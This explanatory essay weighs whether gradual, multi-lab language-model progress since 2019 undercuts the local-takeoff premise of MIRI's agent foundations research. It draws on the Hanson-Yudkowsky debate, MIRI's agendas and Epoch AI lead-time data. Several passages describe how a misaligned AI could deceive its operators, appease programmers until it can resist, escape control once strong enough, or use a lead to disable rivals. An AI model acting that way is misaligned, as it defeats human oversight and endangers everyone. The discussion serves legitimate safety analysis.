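# Did gradual progress by many AI labs after 2019 refute the local-takeoff premise of agent foundations?

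## What is the local-takeoff premise?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend, and keep doing so as they become more capable. Agent foundations is a branch of alignment research on the basic theory of reasoning and goal-directed agents. Its researchers hope the results will let people align AI far more advanced than anything they can test today. Much of the work concerns an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Researchers study how such an agent should form beliefs about an environment too large to fit in its memory, how it should choose when other agents can predict its choice, and when it can trust a smarter successor or a smarter, rewritten version of itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out this programme in 2014.

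"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a local takeoff, one project's AI outgrows everything else in the world, including its rivals. The local-takeoff premise is the expectation, held by the people behind the agent foundations programme, that takeoff will probably be local. In the typical version, as Steven Byrnes recalls in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months. It does this through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps to produce the next.

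### The 2008 debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the premise at length in late 2008, on a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011.

Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", or "AI go FOOM" for short. He used "fast" to mean "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". FOOM meant an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around" that could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. His example was molecular nanotechnology, which the AI might develop by ordering custom proteins over the internet. The event would be local because the AI would far surpass everything else around it. In his 2013 post *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he describes a local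 FOOM as "one-project" and a global one as "whole economy".

His main reason was a feedback loop that history so far lacks. Farming, writing and science all sped up invention, but the human brain stayed the same. An AI that can redesign its own algorithms would improve the thing doing the inventing. Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. An investor who spends $10 of interest each year has received $30 after three years, so the total grows linearly, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the growth rate is proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). He didn't think anyone could solve equations like these to describe a real self-improving AI. He used the comparison only to argue that a trend from before an AI can redesign itself is a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

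The loop could also have a threshold. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons on average, but grows if each leads to 1.0006, so a small, continuous change in this number can completely change the pile's behaviour. Yudkowsky thought an AI's improvements to itself might cross a similar threshold, and he saw some support for this in evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and natural selection, which has no insight, reached that size without any visible slowdown.

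Yudkowsky had a separate argument, based on incompatible designs, for why a single AI would get the benefit. AI programs in 2008 shared little besides raw data and a few general algorithms. Two programs that learned about apples would each store that knowledge in a form the other couldn't use. An improvement made inside one AI would therefore tend to stay there, and so would any further improvements that built on it.

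Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to build tools that improve its own tools, working in secret until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and whose team used its tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights to become effective, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He didn't think Engelbart's team had missed some key idea.

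He expected AI to develop in the same way, with many teams working to common standards, selling to real customers and trading improvements. Yudkowsky, who warned that he might be misstating it, summarised this alternative as a large and varied population of AIs, each good in its own domain, that trade knowledge and skills and take off together as an economy.

Hanson thought past trends gave reason to watch for a transition to world economic growth two or three orders of magnitude faster. The transition would last several years and happen at some time in the next century. He also thought that emulations of human brains might come before other human-level AI. But he doubted that one project would quickly get far ahead of the rest, and he called locality "the real sticking point".

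Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about locality because they disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modular pieces it accumulates. If content matters most, teams that share it will outperform a team that works alone. He compared minds to cities. A planner could lay out a better New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city depends mostly on its many details and many people. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans and some skills that humans lack, yet do not outperform humans in any branch of science.

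Hanson also calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it about a millionfold. He thought this "nowhere near enough", because he estimated that overtaking the world would take more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth. Yudkowsky disputed that estimate. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI up to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach nanotechnology, with further improvement after that. In 2011 he guessed that about ten major insights into intelligence were still missing.

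Neither man had much evidence. The chimpanzee comparison rests on a single evolutionary event, and Hanson's economic history contains at most three large transitions. Both men were reasoning about AI architectures that nobody had built. Hanson never ruled out a local takeoff. In 2011 he said that somebody should be working on the possibility and that he disputed only how likely it was.

### Four claims in one

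The premise combines claims about speed, discontinuity, locality and decisive strategic advantage. Each could be true while some of the others are false, and different evidence bears on each.

Speed is how long takeoff lasts. Yudkowsky's definition says "weeks or hours", but his argument depended little on those figures. Ten days after giving the definition, he wrote that a FOOM lasting two years would still support his argument. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he regarded that whole range as a narrow window. Proof that takeoff must last many months would therefore refute his best guess about speed but leave most of his case intact.

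A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend. Progress can be very fast without being discontinuous if the trend was already steep. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who took up the gradualist side in 2018, proposed a test described in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano predicts that it will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that anyone who can build an impressive machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that the slightly worse one would already have had large effects.

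Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on which quantity is measured, so a claim that it has or hasn't been smooth means little without specifying that quantity. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The growth rate is constant, but somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, while society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

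A takeoff is local if only one project takes off. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the factors that affect whether this happens, but disagreed about which would dominate. Early on, Hanson listed factors that help the best competitor pull further ahead, such as unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and factors that hold it back, including information leaks and shared standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other factors, most importantly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round.

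Speed and locality also affect each other. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Hanson objected that if a two-year FOOM became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. One reply was that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. Another commenter pointed out that a longer FOOM also increases the chance that a second AI starts one somewhere else.

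A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all others combined. Being far ahead in AI might not be enough, since armies, factories and power stations still matter. In Hanson's historical cases, the advantage of being first declined over time. The first humans displaced their nearest relatives almost entirely. With farming, he thought the result was closer to an even split between farmers who spread out and neighbours who copied and interbred with them. Edinburgh got some advantage from being early to the Industrial Revolution, but it needed a large economy around it and didn't take over the world. Hanson attributed much of the decline to information leaking more easily than it used to. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example is best read as an answer to cases like Edinburgh's, because an AI that can make whatever it needs doesn't depend on the economy around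 it.

These claims tend to go together. Astral Codex Ten argues that a slow takeoff would leave the outcome mostly to the usual competition among companies and governments, while a fast one would put whoever has the first AI in complete control. But mixed outcomes are easy to imagine.

Suppose three labs use similar methods and buy the same chips. All three reach human-level AI within a few weeks of one another, and three months later all three run systems far more capable than any human. This takeoff is fast and discontinuous, but it isn't local, because no lab can overpower the other two.

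One project can gain a decisive strategic advantage even if takeoff is slow and smooth. Suppose capability doubles every six months for eight years, and one lab is always nine months ahead. For most of that time, the lead gains the lab some market share. Near the end, the lab has an AI that can disable every rival's computers and defences, while its rivals are still nine months from having one. The lab uses its AI to do this, although a graph of capability would show no sudden jump.

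### What "falsified" can mean here

Nobody has yet seen AI go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it across the board, so no existing observation can directly contradict a claim about how that will happen. Evidence can still count for or against the premise, but "refuted" has to mean something weaker than usual.

Yudkowsky made his forecast easier to test early by naming three outcomes that should not happen. On his analysis, a self-improving AI should not climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Programmers should not be able to push an AI smoothly up to human level and somewhat past it without setting off an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement. He also ruled out Hanson's trading economy of specialised AIs. He thought researchers might push AI smoothly as far as average human ability,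 though this was unlikely, and he said it would "count as a hit against me to some degree". The first two outcomes he ruled out lie at or above human level, so they can't be checked until quite late. Smooth progress below that level would weaken his argument but not refute it.

Evidence can also remove a reason for believing the premise. The argument from incompatible designs was based on the state of AI research in 2008, and Yudkowsky said that anyone who expected this to change would have to make the case. If labs turned out to copy each other's methods within months, the argument would no longer support locality, although a takeoff might still be local for some other reason.

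Hanson later asked for a test of this kind on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after Yudkowsky had cited the success of a Go-playing program as evidence for his view. Hanson wrote that in most products, value comes from many small innovations and rarely from one large one. He argued that human-level AI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a firm's, and that nations grow much more steadily than firms. A local takeoff would therefore require small teams that share little to make innovations far larger and more general than the history of software suggests. He invited people who expect a local takeoff to compile a dataset of software projects and show him a class of AI programs that breaks the pattern.

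The remaining way is to compare how strongly each view predicted what has happened. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking a local takeoff and a shared one equally likely, then sees several labs advance side by side for years. Suppose also that this had a 90% chance under the shared view. If it had only a 10% chance under the local view, the probability of a local takeoff drops from 50% to 10%. If it had a 50% chance under the local view, on the grounds that little of interest happens before the threshold, the probability drops only to about 36%. A view that expects little change before the threshold loses little support when little changes, but it also gains little. Most of the argument about the record since 2019 is over whether 10% or 50% better reflects what people believed the local view predicted beforehand.

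Gradualism is similarly hard to test. Christiano's test cannot be settled until the world economy is growing far faster than it ever has. Yudkowsky also objected that the test could produce the wrong result, since regulation might keep useful AI off the market and leave output flat even if AI's abilities rose smoothly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, find that the field still lacks resolved forecasts for calibrating its methods. They regard the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities. The labs are best placed to measure this, but competition gives them reasons not to share the figures.

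Since 2019, several companies have trained increasingly large language models (systems that learn by predicting text), released them in steps and stayed close to one another as they advanced. Does that record refute the local-takeoff premise? If it refutes only a part, is that part speed, discontinuity, locality or decisive strategic advantage? Did agent foundations ever depend on that part?

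## Did agent foundations depend on a local takeoff?

Agent foundations mostly did not depend on a local takeoff. MIRI's 2014 research agenda rests on the claim that testing alone can't show how a smarter-than-human system will behave. That claim is as strong if ten projects are building such systems as if only one is. The agenda also assumes that an AI could eventually overpower the people trying to correct it, which comes close to the claim about decisive strategic advantage. Locality matters more in MIRI's writing about strategy, where the most likely good outcome is that one careful project is well ahead of the others.

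### The reasons in the 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's agenda in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which they later revised and retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Both versions start from the observation that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A superintelligent system would therefore have reasons to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist operators who try to change it.

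Soares and Fallenstein's first reason for doing theory was that they thought even extensive testing was insufficient unless someone also understood formally why the system should work. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described using a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent machine to find far stranger strategies once it left the test environment.

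This meant knowing exactly what problem the system should solve and why this particular system will solve it. Researchers could start on the first in 2014, but the second requires a working design. They compared the problem to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, searching the whole tree of possible continuations and working backwards from the end. No computer can search the full tree, but without that idea a programmer would find it hard to judge whether a shortcut is sound. The agenda was meant to give general intelligence a similar foundation.

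They conceded that ordinary AI research might have produced that foundation anyway. But engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them. Poorly understood heuristics might be enough to produce a superintelligent system that nobody could then align.

Soares and Fallenstein mention the intelligence explosion only when explaining how they chose their problems. In the discussion section of the original version, they trace the idea to I. J. Good's 1965 proposal. They conclude that machines may do much of the later design work, so people should concentrate on the work they can't safely hand over. In their view, people shouldn't ask an AI how to make AIs accept correction if that AI has reasons to manipulate its programmers. Computer vision is safer to delegate, because an AI with almost any goal would want to see better. People also need to understand a task before they delegate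 it. Someone who knows Bayesian inference can ask a machine for better approximations of it, but asking it to "find good ways to update probabilities" is risky without a theory of probability.

Rival projects appear briefly in the same discussion. Researchers might learn enough to start an intelligence explosion before anyone knows how to align the result, and teams would then have "incentives to cut corners or take risks". Pressure to cut corners is greatest when rivals are close, so this worry fits a tight race at least as well as a single project far in front. In the revised version, Soares and Fallenstein moved the intelligence explosion to a footnote and replaced the sentence about teams with one about a "risky situation" in which powerful AI arrives long before the tools for using it safely. The rest of their case is much the same in both versions, so it can't have depended much on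 an intelligence explosion or on competition between teams.

They never state as a premise that one project's AI will outgrow the rest of the world, but they come close to assuming a decisive strategic advantage. They warn that if programmers punish an AI for trying to take control, it will only learn to appease them until it can "gain a decisive advantage". In the revised version, they write of autonomous agents with "a dominant ability to determine the future". The warning about appeasement doesn't require an AI that could overpower the whole world, since it might be able to overpower only its own programmers. But if the rest of the world could still shut the AI down, the failure would be much less serious than the one they had in mind.

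The individual research problems differ in how much they assume about takeoff, and Vingean reflection assumes the most. It is the problem of how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. The agent can't simulate everything the successor would do, or the successor wouldn't be smarter. It might instead try to prove that the successor reasons soundly, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on such a system therefore can't verify a successor that relies on the same one. The problem matters most under fast recursive self-improvement, when AIs quickly design many generations of successors, and less if people examine and retrain every generation, regardless of how many projects there are.

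Decision theory is, if anything, more relevant to a world with several powerful AIs than to a world with only one, because several AIs would have more occasions to predict one another's choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and recommends betrayal, even though the copy is bound to make the same choice as the agent. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that takes this connection into account, because real agents will deal with others who can predict them. They cite work from 2014 on programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will too.

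Later summaries of the case for this research also leave takeoff out. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, collected the reasons people had given for the largest part of the agenda, the work on agents that reliably pursue the goals they are given. They found four:

- The research teaches useful things about AI safety along the way, whether or not it is the most important work to do.
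- People have to become less confused about agency before they can align advanced AI.
- A theory of rationality could be precise enough for people to build at least one aligned AI from the ground up.
- A theory could be precise enough to predict what any AI will do, however its developers made it.

As Rice and Manheim define them, none of these refers to the length of takeoff or the number of projects, but some depend more than others on what kind of AI arrives first. A theory for building an agent from the ground up is useful only if somebody builds one that way. A theory that predicts any agent's behavior would also cover a neural network whose developers don't understand its reasoning, but such a theory is much harder to find.

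### The premise in MIRI's strategic writing

The local-takeoff premise is easier to see in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, from 2013. The first thesis is that a sufficiently smart AI will set off an intelligence explosion, for example by improving its own algorithms or buying or stealing server time, and will reach very high intelligence before it runs out of quick gains. The other theses are about goals: an AI can have almost any goal, most goals give it reasons to acquire resources, and human values are complex enough that leaving out one part could ruin the result.

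MIRI inferred that building a "Friendly" AI, its term at the time for an aligned AI, takes a large but limited amount of extra work. The AI's goals would have to survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". A cruder AI that rewrote itself with genetic algorithms might start an intelligence explosion without preserving any stable goals.

The post then gives two strategic conclusions. The first is that foundational research should begin as early as possible because basic research is slow. This requires only the claim about extra work. The second is that a careful project must have "some sort of boost over competing projects" so that it finishes before somebody "hacks together" a sloppier self-improving AI. This makes sense only if the first self-improving AI determines what happens next, which relies on locality and decisive strategic advantage. If the rest of the world could contain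 the sloppy AI, the careful project could finish second and still do its job.

MIRI's view of its own role was consistent with the second conclusion. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote in 2013 that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or something functionally equivalent, creating the Friendly AI. MIRI's bylaws, amended that year, allowed for this "as necessary".

In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) gave a more detailed picture by working backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most likely have brought it about. MIRI thought humanity would need a stable period in which to think carefully, and that someone would first have to end the period of acute risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work. The most likely way to do so was with a new technology, developed with the help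 of an aligned AGI that had only the capabilities needed for the job.

MIRI gave two conditions for success at that point. The developers would need to understand in detail how their system solves problems, and a trustworthy, security-conscious project would need a technological lead large enough to let it "spend a substantial amount of time on safety measures". Before this, developers would have to choose approaches to AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align. MIRI aimed its own research at that choice.

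This differs from the picture Yudkowsky defended in 2008. AGI might come from a small start-up or a large multinational collaboration, so the leading project no longer has to begin small, but it does have to be far ahead. MIRI expected that making most approaches to AGI alignable afterwards would require "long, multi-year delays". If a project discovers that its system needs two more years of work, and its rivals are six months behind, it will lose the lead long before the work is done. The project's AGI must also be powerful enough to end the danger from everyone else's. That comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, which the project would use deliberately.

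Some readers took the list for MIRI's own plan, but a follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explains that it describes what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen" if things went well. MIRI was not trying to build AGI. The large lead is therefore a condition for the most likely good outcome. MIRI wasn't predicting that any project would have such a lead, and in 2017 it believed no existing project met all its conditions.

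If several labs have stayed close together since 2019, that makes the success described in the 2017 post harder to reach, but it doesn't contradict a forecast in the post. Someone who accepted the post's reasoning should therefore become more pessimistic, rather than conclude that the danger was imaginary.

According to the follow-up post, MIRI wanted to limit an AGI's capabilities because each additional capability gives developers more to align and more ways to fail. But developers shouldn't rely on the limit, because a good plan should work, or fail safely, even if the system turns out much smarter than they intended. Planning for that possibility is a sensible precaution against a discontinuity, even for someone who thinks one is unlikely.

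### The argument step by step

Together, the agenda and the strategic writing give an argument with six steps. Only the last one needs locality.

| Step | Takeoff claims it needs | If takeoff is gradual and shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A capable enough misaligned AI can stop people from correcting it, so some failures cannot be repaired. | Decisive strategic advantage, or something close to it | Weaker if other AIs can restrain the one that fails |
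| 2. Weaker systems teach people too little about how a stronger one will behave. | None strictly, though speed and discontinuity would strengthen it | Weaker, because people can study more intermediate systems |
| 3. People therefore need to understand why a design is safe before they run it. | None of its own; it follows from steps 1 and 2 | As strong as steps 1 and 2 |
| 4. Ordinary research may not supply this understanding, and people cannot safely leave the job to AI. | None strictly, though speed would strengthen it | Weaker if people have time to check the help they get from early AI |
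| 5. Researchers have time to work out the theory first. | None; it depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives | Slightly stronger, because some of the work can continue during takeoff |
| 6. One careful team's grasp of the theory can decide the outcome. | Locality and decisive strategic advantage | Fails as stated, since every leading developer would have to apply the theory |

The claim that weaker systems teach too little doesn't require a discontinuity. Suppose an AI's abilities grow by 5% every month, and it has a goal its programmers don't share. While it is too weak to escape their control, its best strategy is to behave well, so it passes every test. Once escape becomes possible, its best strategy changes, even though its abilities grew by the same 5% that month. Smooth progress still helps, because some AIs may try to escape too early, and people can learn from those attempts. How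 much they would learn is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between deception and simpler faults.

Whether there is time for theory depends on when dangerous AI arrives. In the revised agenda, Soares and Fallenstein ask why anyone should start work if smarter-than-human AI is "likely to be decades away". They thought the research would help whether such systems came in ten years or a hundred. A local takeoff might begin next year and a shared one in fifty years, or the reverse, so there may be too little time for theory under either kind of takeoff. A fast takeoff would leave little time for research once it started, which makes earlier work more valuable.

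Close competition directly weakens the last step. If one careful project is far ahead, only that project has to understand the theory. If five labs are equally advanced and each could build a system that does irreparable damage, all five have to understand the theory and be willing to accept the disadvantages of using it. Having the theory is then no longer enough, though it may be just as necessary as before.

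Hanson thought much more of the argument depended on local takeoff. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017) compared future AI to organisations. Firms and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet law, competition, social norms and politics keep them largely under control. An AI's builders also have their own reasons not to lose control of it. Since so little was known about future designs, he suggested that everyone else should mostly wait and deal with problems as they appear. He made an exception for a local intelligence explosion, because the usual checks might then fail and safety would depend more on the system starting from a safe design.

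Two years later, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, Hanson still expected people to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. He also doubted that people had to solve any large problems together in advance.

One reply, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, cites Paul Christiano, who considers alignment work urgent although he doesn't think a local explosion is very likely. His example shows that the two views are compatible, but not that the urgency is justified. Hanson's argument is best taken as a challenge to the first two steps. Waiting is reasonable if other parties can restrain an AI that fails and if problems can be seen early. A local takeoff would undermine both conditions, but so could other things. For example, an AI that appeases its programmers until it can resist them gives no early sign of a problem, even in a world with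 many projects.

### Dewey's doubts

The best-known outside criticism of agent foundations barely concerned takeoff. It was a 2017 assessment of research on highly reliable agent designs by Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, one of MIRI's funders. He and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for the research, and he used a simple one instead. The simple case was that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that for many plausible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough. It was also that without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, its designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. Soares called this a decent summary, with some changes.

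Dewey agreed with much of it, including that existing formal models of agents were unsatisfying, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that some systems would have a point of no return. His main doubt was whether this kind of theory would apply to the first advanced AI systems, and he put the chance at about 25%. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, was close to the kind of theory MIRI wanted, but it didn't seem to have been applicable to real systems.

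He also gave weight to the opinions of other researchers. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers. Some found individual results impressive, but overall the reviews gave him the impression that the work had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical research.

Dewey was about 75% confident that research on training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of looked more promising. He put the chance that a mature theory of agent design would significantly help at about 20% if researchers did little other alignment work, and about 10% after accounting for the alternatives. He still recommended supporting MIRI's research at roughly its existing size, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it.

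One of Dewey's points does bear on takeoff. He thought that if a lack of basic theory exposed AI to many unexpected problems, some informative failures would probably happen before systems became extremely powerful. He was fairly sure that other failures would not appear early, including those in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. He therefore partly disagreed with the claim that weaker systems teach too little, and he could have held this view even if one project had been far ahead of the rest.

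Dewey also thought the theory was less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would resemble the machine learning of 2017. Later events support this doubt more clearly than his others. The leading labs advanced by training larger neural networks, and nobody built those networks from a theory of rational agents. But this evidence concerns the kind of AI that succeeded, and it would count against the theory just as much if a single lab had trained all the large models.

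Soares's reply shows more clearly why a lead matters. He thought a safety-conscious team with a seriously flawed design was less likely to cause a catastrophe than to fail to build AGI at all, or to see plainly that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it "in any reasonable amount of time". How much time is reasonable depends on how close the rivals are. Such a team would be worse off with several labs advancing together than in a local takeoff that it was winning.

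### Why MIRI stepped back

MIRI began to move away from a purely theoretical programme in 2017, before the labs scaled up language models. It cited "recent changes to our overall picture of the strategic landscape" and planned to hire about ten research staff, mostly software engineers, while continuing its work on agent foundations. In November 2018 it described the new research as a search for low-level foundations for AI that would be transparent and alignable from the start. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments that reduce their errors. MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private by default, partly because it worried that they might help others build more capable AI.

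In December 2020 Soares reported that the new programme had made limited progress and that senior staff had become more pessimistic about it. MIRI was looking for other plans. In January 2024 it announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It would continue some alignment research, but had become more doubtful that this would succeed in time unless policy first gave the field longer to work.

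In these statements, MIRI said that its preferred research had gone badly and that too little time was left. It did not give gradual progress or the number of competing labs as a reason. By its own account, then, the argument failed at the step that assumed there would be time to do the theory first, and that step never depended on a local takeoff. The international halt that MIRI now favours also would not require a careful project years ahead of its rivals, since it would give every developer the extra time that only the leader had in the 2017 picture.

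## Has any lab pulled away from the others since 2019?

Judging by released models, no lab has pulled away for good. OpenAI was almost a year ahead after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Since then, rivals have usually caught up with its best model within two to five months, though OpenAI has been in front most of the time. Nobody outside the labs knows how far ahead their unreleased models are. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had strong systems that the public could not use, or could use only in part.

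### Who has been in front

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

In July 2026 Epoch used the index to work out which model had been the best at each date since GPT-4's release. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

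In *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times". This is easy to misread, because Epoch counted models rather than companies. Between April and October 2025 OpenAI took the lead with o3 and then replaced it with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. That adds four to Epoch's count, but only o3 took the lead from another company. Counting by company, with Epoch's dates and scores, gives fewer changes and longer leads:

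| In front from | Company | Model that took the lead | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 194 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 |
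| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 201 (to 30 June 2026) |

That makes eight changes of lead between companies, but a reasonable count could go as high as eleven. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 155.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 155.9. Crediting Anthropic with the lead for part of that day adds two changes. The third depends on which version of Epoch's scores is used. In June 2026 Epoch had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, as ProPakistani reported. By July Epoch had recalculated its scores, and GPT-5.5 Pro led again by 161.3 to 161.0.

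OpenAI led for 683 of the 852 days from the end of February 2024 to the end of June 2026, or about 80%. Anthropic led for 124 days and Google for 45. No other company led, including xAI and Meta, which also train very large models. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen.

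One company was usually ahead, and two others passed it from time to time, so the race was less evenly matched than 17 lead changes in 28 months would suggest.

Epoch publishes no scores for models from before 2023, because few of them took enough of the same tests. Its provisional estimates suggest that no earlier model led for as long as GPT-4, but they are very uncertain, so Epoch's data offer little evidence about leads before 2023. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is smaller than the margin of error. Counting only statistically clear changes would make several leads moderately longer.

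Other rankings suggest that the top labs were still close together in late 2026. In September, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on its index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta as the third-ranked lab. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Later that month, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 still led the same index at maximum effort. The leaders were tied at 62 one effort setting lower.

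OpenAI's own comparison is more favorable to OpenAI. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. But IBTimes UK pointed out in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113.

### How far ahead the leaders were

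A ranking of the labs doesn't show how far apart they are. We can convert a gap in the index to time by dividing it by the rate at which the best score rises, which has been about 15 points a year since 2024. When GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead in March 2026, it was 2.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, its closest rival from another company, which is a lead of a little under two months.

This conversion can overstate how long a rival needs to catch up. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, while Anthropic's best model scored 134.3. By this conversion, that 8.4-point gap equals almost seven months. But Anthropic released a model within a point of o1 after ten weeks, and Google passed o1 after 98 days. The first o1 models, released in September 2024, were "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Rivals probably needed less time because OpenAI had already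 shown that this approach worked, so they could go straight to it.

Lead time, the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do now, can also be read directly from Epoch's dates. It took 352 days for another company to match GPT-4. For OpenAI's later leaders it took much less:

- o1 (December 2024): 98 days
- o3 (April 2025): 84 days
- GPT-5 (August 2025): 103 days
- GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025): 56 days
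- GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026): 84 days

After GPT-4, the OpenAI model that rivals took longest to pass was o3-pro, at a little over five months. These figures come from release dates and from scores with wide margins of error, so the differences between them mean little. But they give no sign that OpenAI's lead was growing. If a lab's advantage helped it gain a larger one, as in Yudkowsky's picture of a takeoff, later models should have been harder to match than earlier ones.

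### How far behind the freely available models are

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. A few companies can keep an ability to themselves only until the best of these open-weight models have it too.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it generously counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points also comes to about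 six months at 15 points a year.

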